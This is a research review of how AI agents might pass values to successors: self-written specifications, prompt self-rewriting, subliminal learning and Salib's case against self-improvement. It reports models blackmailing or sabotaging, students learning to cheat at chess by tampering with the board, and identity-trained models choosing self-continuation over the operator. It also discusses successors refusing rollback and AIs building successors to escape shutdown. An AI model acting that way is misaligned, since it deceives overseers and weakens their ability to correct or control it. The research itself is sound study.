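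Another of their experiments comes closer to a model idealizing itself. Claude Sonnet 4 answered users who wanted advice about ethical dilemmas, then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. The researchers trained a model on these conversations and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The average rate was about 1% after training on the rewritten answers and 19% after training on the original answers. Claude Sonnet 4's own rate was 22%.

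So a model can revise its answers to be better than what it normally says, and the revised answers can produce a much better successor than the originals would. But Claude had a written standard to follow as it revised, and nobody mistook the revised answers for a record of its normal behavior. The result supports passing on an aspiration. A model that could compare its answers only with a flattering self-image might have seen little to change.

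The mistaken ideal has less direct support. Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of document, some framed as what Anthropic wants Claude to be like and others as what Claude is in fact like. On tests of how well models recalled the constitution and avoided making things up about it, every kind of document worked better than the same content written as questions and answers. A model can evidently learn an ideal as a fact about itself, but these tests don't measure whether it then lives up to that ideal more or less than it would have lived up to an aspiration.

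The effect of a document may also depend on the training that comes after it. Baines and colleagues taught models a charter for dispatching trading ships. They also gave a Gemma model further training on choices where the charter and the profit motive favored the same option. When this further training used worked examples, having read about the charter made a 34% difference to how often the model followed it. When it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8%, and the model mostly chose profit.

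Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that their improvements persisted through reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that Anthropic's later training includes tasks that reward harmless conduct, whereas the ship model could earn full marks without any commitment to the charter. Baines and colleagues also caution that their methods may not match those of the leading companies. If the difference in rewards is the reason, an ideal needs later training to reinforce it, and the company is unlikely to train against a fault that the document says the model doesn't have.

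### Whether anyone notices the gap

The main argument against idealization is that faults nobody acknowledges go uncorrected. The strength of this argument depends on how the company builds the successor. If it trained a new network only on the old model's description of its values, the successor would mostly lack any fault the description left out. But if the successor starts from the old model's weights, or trains on examples the old model wrote or graded, it can inherit the fault anyway.

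Anthropic ran into a version of this problem when Kutasov and colleagues tried using a preference model, a program that scores answers for training, to pick out good examples of conduct in ethical dilemmas. This worked even less well than only filtering out examples of misbehavior, which had reduced misbehavior just from 22% to 15%. The researchers think the preference model, like Claude at the time, had a poor sense of appropriate behavior in these situations. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 write the advice rather than Claude Opus 4, because Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehavior they were trying to remove. They could make that choice because they had measured the misbehavior, whereas a company that relied on Opus 4's description of itself might have had no reason to prefer Sonnet 4.

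A second argument is that the successor inherits the self-image without the conduct. In the ship experiments, when the Gemma model could reason in writing, it often brought up the charter, and sometimes quoted phrases it had seen only in the documents, before choosing profit anyway. The model that turned to profit after a few contrary examples still endorsed the charter in conversation, although it followed the charter less as doing so became more expensive. If a model like this wrote the next specification, the document would probably praise the charter too, and a company that read only the documents would wrongly conclude that several generations of models had followed it faithfully.

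It may also matter how the successor reacts when it notices that it has broken one of its own rules. A single flattering review disproves "I never flatter" but not "I try not to flatter." A successor that believes it never flatters has to explain the review away or decide that the document is about some other model. Carlsmith said that Claude's constitution discusses this situation and tells Claude that having done something bad and out of character doesn't mean it is no longer itself. He also thinks that a relationship with a model is bound to fail if it depends on falsehoods, because future models will be far more intelligent than people and will see through the falsehoods. A capable successor could check a claim about flattery against its own reviews.

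A text can describe good conduct as normal without making a false claim about the old model. "A good assistant gives a story the same score whoever wrote it" depicts the ideal as vividly as a false claim would. One possible objection is that the false belief is what makes the ideal effective, since people who think of themselves as honest may find it harder to lie than people who are only trying to be honest. The research on stories and on documents about AI systems makes this plausible for models, because those texts described good conduct as normal.

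### What models keep and drop when they rewrite themselves

The remaining argument is that a model will leave out useful values because they sound unflattering or unimportant. Experiments in which models rewrite their own instructions offer some evidence for this, although they involve prompts rather than training.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models write their own *system prompt*, the instructions a model reads before a conversation starts. Each model began with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted it, rejected it, or declared itself finished. Whenever a model adopted a prompt, it wrote a message to its successor explaining the change. The models could do whatever they liked in a third of the 54 runs, had to make themselves happier in another third, and had to make themselves better, by their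 own definition of "better", in the rest.

Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model. No model wrote down a value that favored deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power. A specification consisting of these shared values would be pleasant to read, but readers would learn little from it about the particular model. Stroganov measured the overlap between two prompts by dividing the number of values they shared by the number that appeared in either. The overlap averaged 0.59 for two final prompts by the same model and 0.48 for prompts by different models, so the prompts carried only a weak trace of the model that wrote them.

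The models differed much more in when they stopped. Stroganov also tested some of the changes they adopted in the runs where they tried to become better. He had the model answer one of its own test questions under the old prompt and the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. If its choice flipped when he swapped the order of the answers, he counted them as indistinguishable.

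| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | Drafts it rejected | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

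GPT-4o went through 101 versions in one run and announced significant improvements along the way, but none of the sampled changes made a difference it could reliably detect. GPT-5.1 more often preferred the answers it gave before its changes, mostly because the newer ones were wordier and less concrete. Even the first prompt a model wrote for itself beat having no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons. Models can therefore be confident that they are improving a successor when their changes have no effect or make it slightly worse. There were only three runs per condition, and the models are no longer at the frontier, so the differences between particular models matter less than the fact that this happens.

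Many models also dropped values. In 22 of the 54 runs, a prompt left out honesty, helpfulness, safety or the admission of uncertainty after an earlier one had included it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, trying to make itself happier, cut its prompt from 269 words to eight, removing helpfulness and uncertainty: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Its reason was that values generate behavior, so instructions for carrying them out are unnecessary. Its own tests in more than 15 situations showed no loss of ability.

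Sonnet may well have been right about itself, because its training had already made it a helpful assistant and the prompt only had to add to that. A successor trained from scratch would not have those habits. A model that tests a draft specification as a prompt on its own copies could easily conclude that a value is unnecessary when the copies already have it from training.

None of this shows that the models acted differently, because Stroganov classified the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. The prompts also don't show why a value disappeared. Sonnet seems to have dropped helpfulness for brevity, and GPT-4o and Gemini-3 Pro kept replacing one set of words with another. It is plausible but untested that models drop values because those values sound unflattering.

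In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 one of several short value statements, had it improve a program over 15 sessions, and measured what it produced. The statements included "openness" (prefer bold changes to safe ones) and "conservation" (reuse proven approaches). In one experiment, on a programming contest problem, the agent could also edit its values from session to session.

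| Values at the start | Average score, values fixed | Average score, values editable |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

Editing helped the agents that started with the worst values for the task and hurt the ones that started with the best, shrinking the gap between them from about 60,000 points to about 20,000. A preliminary reading found that the value statements grew to several times their original length and became highly specific to the task. They don't seem to have converged on a moderate set of values, even though the scores moved towards the middle. Such specific values could be a problem for a successor that has to do something else, but nobody tested the edited values on other tasks.

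The result is consistent with both sides of the argument, since a model that can edit its values can remove one that holds it back or one that was helping. Whether a value helps also depends on what is measured. On the two tasks where language models reviewed the programs closely, conservation produced code that scored lower but was rated easier to maintain on average, though the ratings overlapped. An agent that kept only the values that raised its score would drop conservation, and its users might not notice the loss until they had to repair the code. The experiment shows how a model revises a statement of values rather than how it idealizes its own, because researchers had assigned these agents their values.

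### Passing on an account of what one is

A self-image can also include claims about what the model is, and these can drift a long way over successive versions. When GPT-4o was rewriting its prompt to make itself happier, it acknowledged in early versions that, as an AI, it doesn't experience emotions as people do. By the tenth version it had removed every reference to being an AI, and by the twentieth it wrote of finding deep joy in the "boundless dance of existence." Each version started from the one before, so a successor could inherit a thoroughly false self-model even if no single predecessor had invented much of it. The instruction to become happier presumably caused much of this drift, although Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 kept describing themselves as AI systems under the same instruction.

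Hao and Ho trained models on new accounts of what "I" refers to, and tested whether models pass such accounts on when they control a successor. "I" could mean the model's weights, its current running process, its family of related models, its objective or its preferences. Models trained to identify with their family became 27 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to retire the whole series, but 17 to 35 points less likely to reject any of the other changes, such as replacing their own weights.

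In one scenario, the model prepares training data for a successor. The data contain six groups of examples, each teaching a different account of what "I" means, and the model can keep the groups equal or increase one to half the total. The models increased the group that taught their own account in 67% to 88% of responses, depending on the account. Before they were trained on that account, the same models had also increased one of the groups two-thirds of the time, so the training mostly changed which group they picked.

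In another scenario, the operator asks for a successor, and the model decides whether the successor will follow the operator, answer to the old model, or be the old model's continuation. Models without the training chose the operator 96% of the time. Models trained to identify with their family, objective or preferences chose the operator 41% to 46% of the time, and most of the rest chose continuation. A statement of identity in a specification could therefore affect whom the successor's own successors serve.

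These were forced choices in hypothetical situations, and no model had access to a real successor or its training data. The scenarios also explicitly raised the question of identity. A model preparing ordinary training data might never think about what "I" refers to, and might pass on its own account only because it happens to write that way.

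## Whether building a successor requires written values

An agent could avoid these errors if it never had to write its values down. Step 2 of the argument assumes that building a successor gives the agent a reason to do so. The critic who debated Ruthenis doubted this, because the agent could deploy an exact copy of itself, or a version of itself with some further training, rather than risk writing down a goal that may not match what it cares about. The copy would still check whether a file exists elsewhere before deleting it, even if nobody had noticed the habit.

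Ruthenis replied that a sufficiently capable agent could write the goal correctly, and that a successor with one explicit goal might be more effective than a copy run by many heuristics. Ruthenis didn't show that it would be more effective. Even if both points are right, an agent that is not yet that capable would do better with the unwritten routes, as long as they work.

### Exact copies

A language model can't normally read its own weights, but one that works as an agent on a computer can copy the file that contains them. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that this copying is exact and takes few resources. It also requires no self-knowledge. The copy has all of the original's dormant habits and mistaken beliefs about itself.

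An exact copy of an AI system is no better than the original, and random changes to the copy are unlikely to improve it. Hintze had small networks, with about 10,000 weights each, write programs that copied their own weights with occasional random changes. Networks whose programs did better at a simple game of catching falling blocks had more offspring. The first network handled 50% of the blocks correctly. After up to 5,000 generations, the working descendants averaged only 57% to 60%, because most changes that had any effect broke the copying program. At the highest rate of change, most populations died out. Twelve survived because a mutation had disabled the line of code that made the changes, and from then on every child was an exact copy. Results from networks this small are weak evidence about large models, but an agent that wants a more capable successor will probably have to train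 one.

Two systems with identical weights can also have different goals. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) imagines a system that has learned to value the metal it bends itself. Its copy values the metal that the copy bends, so the two compete for metal. Salib expects goals like this to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. This is a minor concern for the model in the opening example, since two assistants that check before deleting don't interfere with each other. It would be more serious for a model whose goal is to have the highest ratings.

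Salib adds that a large group of copies might behave in ways no single copy would choose, as companies and governments do. A commenter on Salib's shorter version of the paper suggested deleting each copy once it finishes its task and never letting copies make copies. That should keep their goals close to the original's, but it gives the agent more helpers rather than a better successor.

### Further training from the same weights

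An agent could instead build its successor by further training its own weights. Most of its dispositions would probably survive brief training on a new programming language, and the agent wouldn't have to know what they were. But training can change much more than anyone intended. For example, models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful advice about crime and health.

The agent might try to keep its values steady by training the successor with the same scoring rule that was used to train the agent. The rule is ordinary code, so it is easy to find and copy. Salib argues that this wouldn't work, because a system can learn to value something that merely went along with a high score. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a system for opening chests, each of which required a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so collecting every key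 raised its score. When the researchers put the system in a place with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys it could before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. A successor trained with the same rule in a place full of keys would probably learn to value something other than keys.

The first system would have to discover its love of keys before it could deliberately pass it on. Salib points out that learned goals are spread over billions of weights, so the system would have to interpret those goals before it could align a successor with them. Self-knowledge is therefore necessary again, but only for values that further training would remove. An agent must know something about its values to predict which ones those are.

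Another commenter suggested making small changes, checking the result each time, and restoring a backup if something went wrong. Salib replied that a successor whose goals had changed would want to keep its new goals, so it wouldn't restore the backup. That is a good objection if the successor controls the backups, but its preferences matter much less if the company controls them, at least until the successor can get around the company.

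Small changes can also add up without any of them looking alarming. Suppose the old model checks for copies before 80% of deletions, and each of 50 rounds of training lowers that rate by 1% of its current value. The final rate is 0.8 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 48%. The agent should therefore compare each version with the original as well as with the version before it.

### Training a new model on the old one's output

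If the successor has a different architecture, the old weights won't fit into it. A company can still train the new network to imitate what the old model writes, which is called *distillation*. The old model's values then have to reach the successor through that text. The old model doesn't have to describe its values, but someone has to choose the prompts it responds to.

Hintze tested how much of a parent model's ability a child model could learn from the parent's output. The parent was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, one of the smallest pre-trained language models, and the child had the same architecture but started from random weights. Hintze trained the child on text that the parent generated without a prompt, to match the probability the parent gave to every possible next word. After about two billion tokens and two days on a rented processor, the child had recovered about a third of the parent's advantage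 over guessing on standard benchmarks. Hintze's projections suggest that even 100 billion tokens would leave it well short of the parent.

The losses were uneven. The child agreed with its parent most on text that resembled the parent's own samples, and it kept more of the facts on which the parent's confidence was highest. Hintze measured knowledge rather than values, but a disposition that rarely shows up in the old model's writing would probably be among the first to be lost. If a company knew which situations bring out the old model's habits, it could reduce the loss by prompting the model with them.

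### A love of cats in a list of numbers

Models can still pass on some dispositions through text that has nothing to do with them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They throw out any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student" model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction about cats. When asked for its favorite animal, the student says "cat" more often than it did before training.

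Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between models built on the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their theoretical explanation relies on the two models starting from the same weights. A simplified version, for one small step of training, goes as follows. Let both models start from the same weights, and let Δ be the small change that made the teacher love cats. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the network's outputs on some list of numbers respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If training reduces the squared difference, one step of size η changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

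Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student against the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. If the cat training affected the teacher's outputs on that list at all, the step moves the student partly in the same direction. When the two models start from different weights, *J*Δ doesn't describe the difference between their outputs, so the guarantee no longer holds.

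Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile product of low-rank adapters. In their experiments, it was strongest for medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. It also depended on context. One student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers with that prompt but only 13% without it.

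Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. They also found that shared starting weights help a great deal but aren't necessary. The table shows results for number lists in the Pythia models, with gains in percentage points. A student "beat every control" if it gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any student trained on an ordinary model's numbers did.

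| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Tang and colleagues tested a different training method, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. They found no consistent advantage for identical models. But those probabilities included the ones for animal names, and removing the names from the training signal greatly weakened the effect. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment, too, can pass to a student when the teacher only scores text that the student wrote.

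### What gets through, and what arrives changed

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transmitted traits more complicated than a fondness for cats. They trained a teacher to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. A student trained on the teacher's number lists answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names. For female names that the teacher's training had not included, the rate was 20.2%.

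This result is striking for step 2 because models have been especially bad at describing the conditions under which they behave a certain way. A student can evidently learn part of a condition from data that contains neither the condition nor the behavior.

Models can pass on faults in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues also steered a teacher model to cheat at chess by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Suppose a company trains its successor on a document that condemns flattery, but also on thousands of harmless-looking programs written by the old, flattering model. Nobody has tested this, but the successor might learn to flatter from the programs, even if the company removed every flattering sentence from the data.

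Subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on values deliberately. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh et al., 2026) compared students of teachers that loved cats with students of teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they love, students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teachers did so in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The students had mostly inherited the topic, not the attitude. The attitude did transfer for the color crimson, which students named as their favorite 65% of the time if the teacher loved it and 3% of the time if the teacher hated it. A model that detests flattery could therefore produce a successor that brings up flattery more often but doesn't detest it.

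The student may also end up with a neighboring trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a related preference more strongly than the teacher's own. The strength of a teacher's preference is also an imperfect guide to what it passes on. When Tang and colleagues used first-person instead of third-person documents to make a teacher fond of bears, the teacher liked bears more but its students picked up less of the preference. Even an agent that knew its own values perfectly couldn't use them to predict what a student would learn from its data.

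### Asking the old model

The company could also give the successor a very short written goal that refers to the old model's values without describing them, such as "do what your predecessor would approve of." The old model could then judge cases as they come up without having to summarize its values. The company could store the old model and let the successor consult it.

A successor built to do what the old model would approve of may behave differently from one built to do what the old model would have done. If the old model flatters authors but disapproves of flattery, the first successor will score stories honestly and the second will add three points. Relying on approval passes on the values the old model endorses, with the same bias towards a flattering self-image as a written specification. Copying the old model's behaviour passes on the values it acts on, but also makes the successor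 repeat the old model's mistakes.

The old model's approval becomes a worse guide as the successor becomes more capable. Some shard theorists object that an agent that searches for plans an evaluator will rate highly has a reason to find plans that fool the evaluator. For example, the old model may approve a plan to reorganize a hospital's records because it finds the summary persuasive and can't follow the details. Others reply that perfect evaluators and perfectly instilled values are equally unrealistic, and that it isn't obvious which kind of imperfection is worse. The gap in ability seems decisive here, because an old model can probably supervise a slightly better version of itself, but perhaps not one many generations ahead.

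The successor must also come to care about its predecessor's approval. Training might instead teach it to care about something that usually goes along with approval, such as a confident tone, just as training taught the system in Salib's example to care about keys.

### Checking that the values arrived

The best objection to all four routes is that the builder still has to check whether they worked. A company that copies a model exactly can compare the two files. With any other route, someone has to compare the successor with a standard, and a written specification is the obvious choice.

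The company could use the old model as the standard by giving both models the same tasks and looking for differences, which doesn't require a description of either model's values. If the successor deletes files without checking and the old model doesn't, the difference will show up even if neither model has ever mentioned the habit.

A habit that affects how a model handles deletions will show up only if the tasks include some deletions. If a habit matters in one task in a thousand, the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen tasks include none where it matters is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. It takes about 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of including at least one. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes the main threat from subliminal learning as a trait that nobody specified or tested for. Testing also determines what lasts over many generations. In one of Hintze's experiments,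 a very small model passed on a program that included 100 facts, such as the capital of France, but only the accuracy and speed of copying decided which offspring continued the line. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had mutated and the model could answer 84 of the questions. Values that no test checks could drift in a similar way.

Some tools can find a change in a successor with much less prior knowledge of what to look for than a behavioral test requires. Amjith and colleagues' "weight lens" translates the difference between a model's weights before and after training into words. It identified the inherited trait in nearly every student, including traits that had no visible effect on the images the researchers tested. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* compares the changes that different sets of training data make to a student's weights. The changes from learning each task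 differ, but a trait inherited from the teacher is common to all the sets. However, a word like "cat" doesn't show whether the model likes cats, which is a serious gap because students often inherit a topic without the teacher's attitude toward it.

It is harder to decide which differences matter, because a better successor should sometimes act differently. Suppose the successor deletes a file at once because it has already seen in the system's records that a backup exists. The old model would have stopped to look for one. Both act as though they care about not losing the file. To see this, a judge needs some idea of what the checking is for, and the old model's record may support more than one answer, as it did in the case of the woman's letters.

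However, the judge can do without a complete specification by asking the old model, or the people who used it, which of two outcomes they prefer in particular cases. A few hundred recorded answers make a usable standard without a general account of values. This seems sufficient for a modest upgrade of the same weights, so step 2 overstates what the agent must do in that case. But if the successor has a new architecture and much greater abilities, most of the interesting differences will fall outside the recorded cases, and the judge will have to generalize. A written account also lets outsiders check the work, which they can't do with a private comparison between two models.

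### Declining to build one

An agent that can neither write its values down nor trust the other routes could decide not to build a successor. Salib argues that many AI systems would prefer this. The usual argument for AI risk is that people can't be sure a more capable system will share their goals, and that such a system would have reasons to gain power and protect itself whatever its goals. An AI considering a more capable successor faces the same danger. Being an AI doesn't help it much, because it can read its scoring rule but not its learned goals.

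A successor will want to build a successor of its own, so an agent that looks ahead needs some assurance that each later, more capable version will also solve the problem of passing on values. If the agent's values differ from those of the people who built it, it has evidence that this problem is hard, because at least one attempt has already failed.

Whether an AI would actually hold back depends, in Salib's account, on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognizing the risk, improving itself, and aligning the improved system. Salib expects that order, from easiest to hardest. Most people can understand the risk, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody knows how to align them reliably. Salib therefore predicts that AI systems will reach roughly human ability and then, if they have their way, stop until they have solved alignment. *Alignment Problems All the Way Down*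 similarly locates the danger at middling competence, where a system can build another optimizer but can't align it or see that building it is a bad idea. (Its author later called the post "pretty confused and confusing.")

Part of the order Salib predicted has held up. GPT-4 could explain the risk while it was still poor at machine learning research, and newer models are much better at it. The predicted pause has not happened, and models do a growing share of the work on their successors. But this is a weak test of the prediction, because people decided to build those successors and told the models to work on them.

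Commenters on Salib's shorter version made the more basic objection that improvement doesn't have to be risky. People take medication and learn new techniques without much fear of losing their values, and an AI could add faster processors, better information or narrow tools. Those additions might make it capable enough to make deeper changes safely. Salib agreed that some improvements are safer, but doubted that they would increase an AI's abilities as much as the risky ones. Salib also noted that a large increase in speed alone might change how a system behaves.

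An AI may also think that waiting is more dangerous than building a successor. If a rival is about to deploy something stronger, or the company is about to shut the AI down, an imperfect successor may be better by the AI's own standards than none. Salib suggests that AI systems could agree among themselves to hold back, for instance by showing one another their code. That would work only if they could interpret the relevant parts of the code, and their inability to do this is what kept them from reading their own goals. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* disagrees with Salib and predicts that AI systems will improve themselves once they can, because greater intelligence helps with almost any aim.

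Limited self-knowledge gives an agent a reason to wait to build a successor only if the agent knows its self-knowledge is limited. Salib's argument also assumes that the agent cares what future systems value. A model might care about giving honest answers in its own conversations but have no preference about what its successor does. Such a model would build the successor because someone asked it to.
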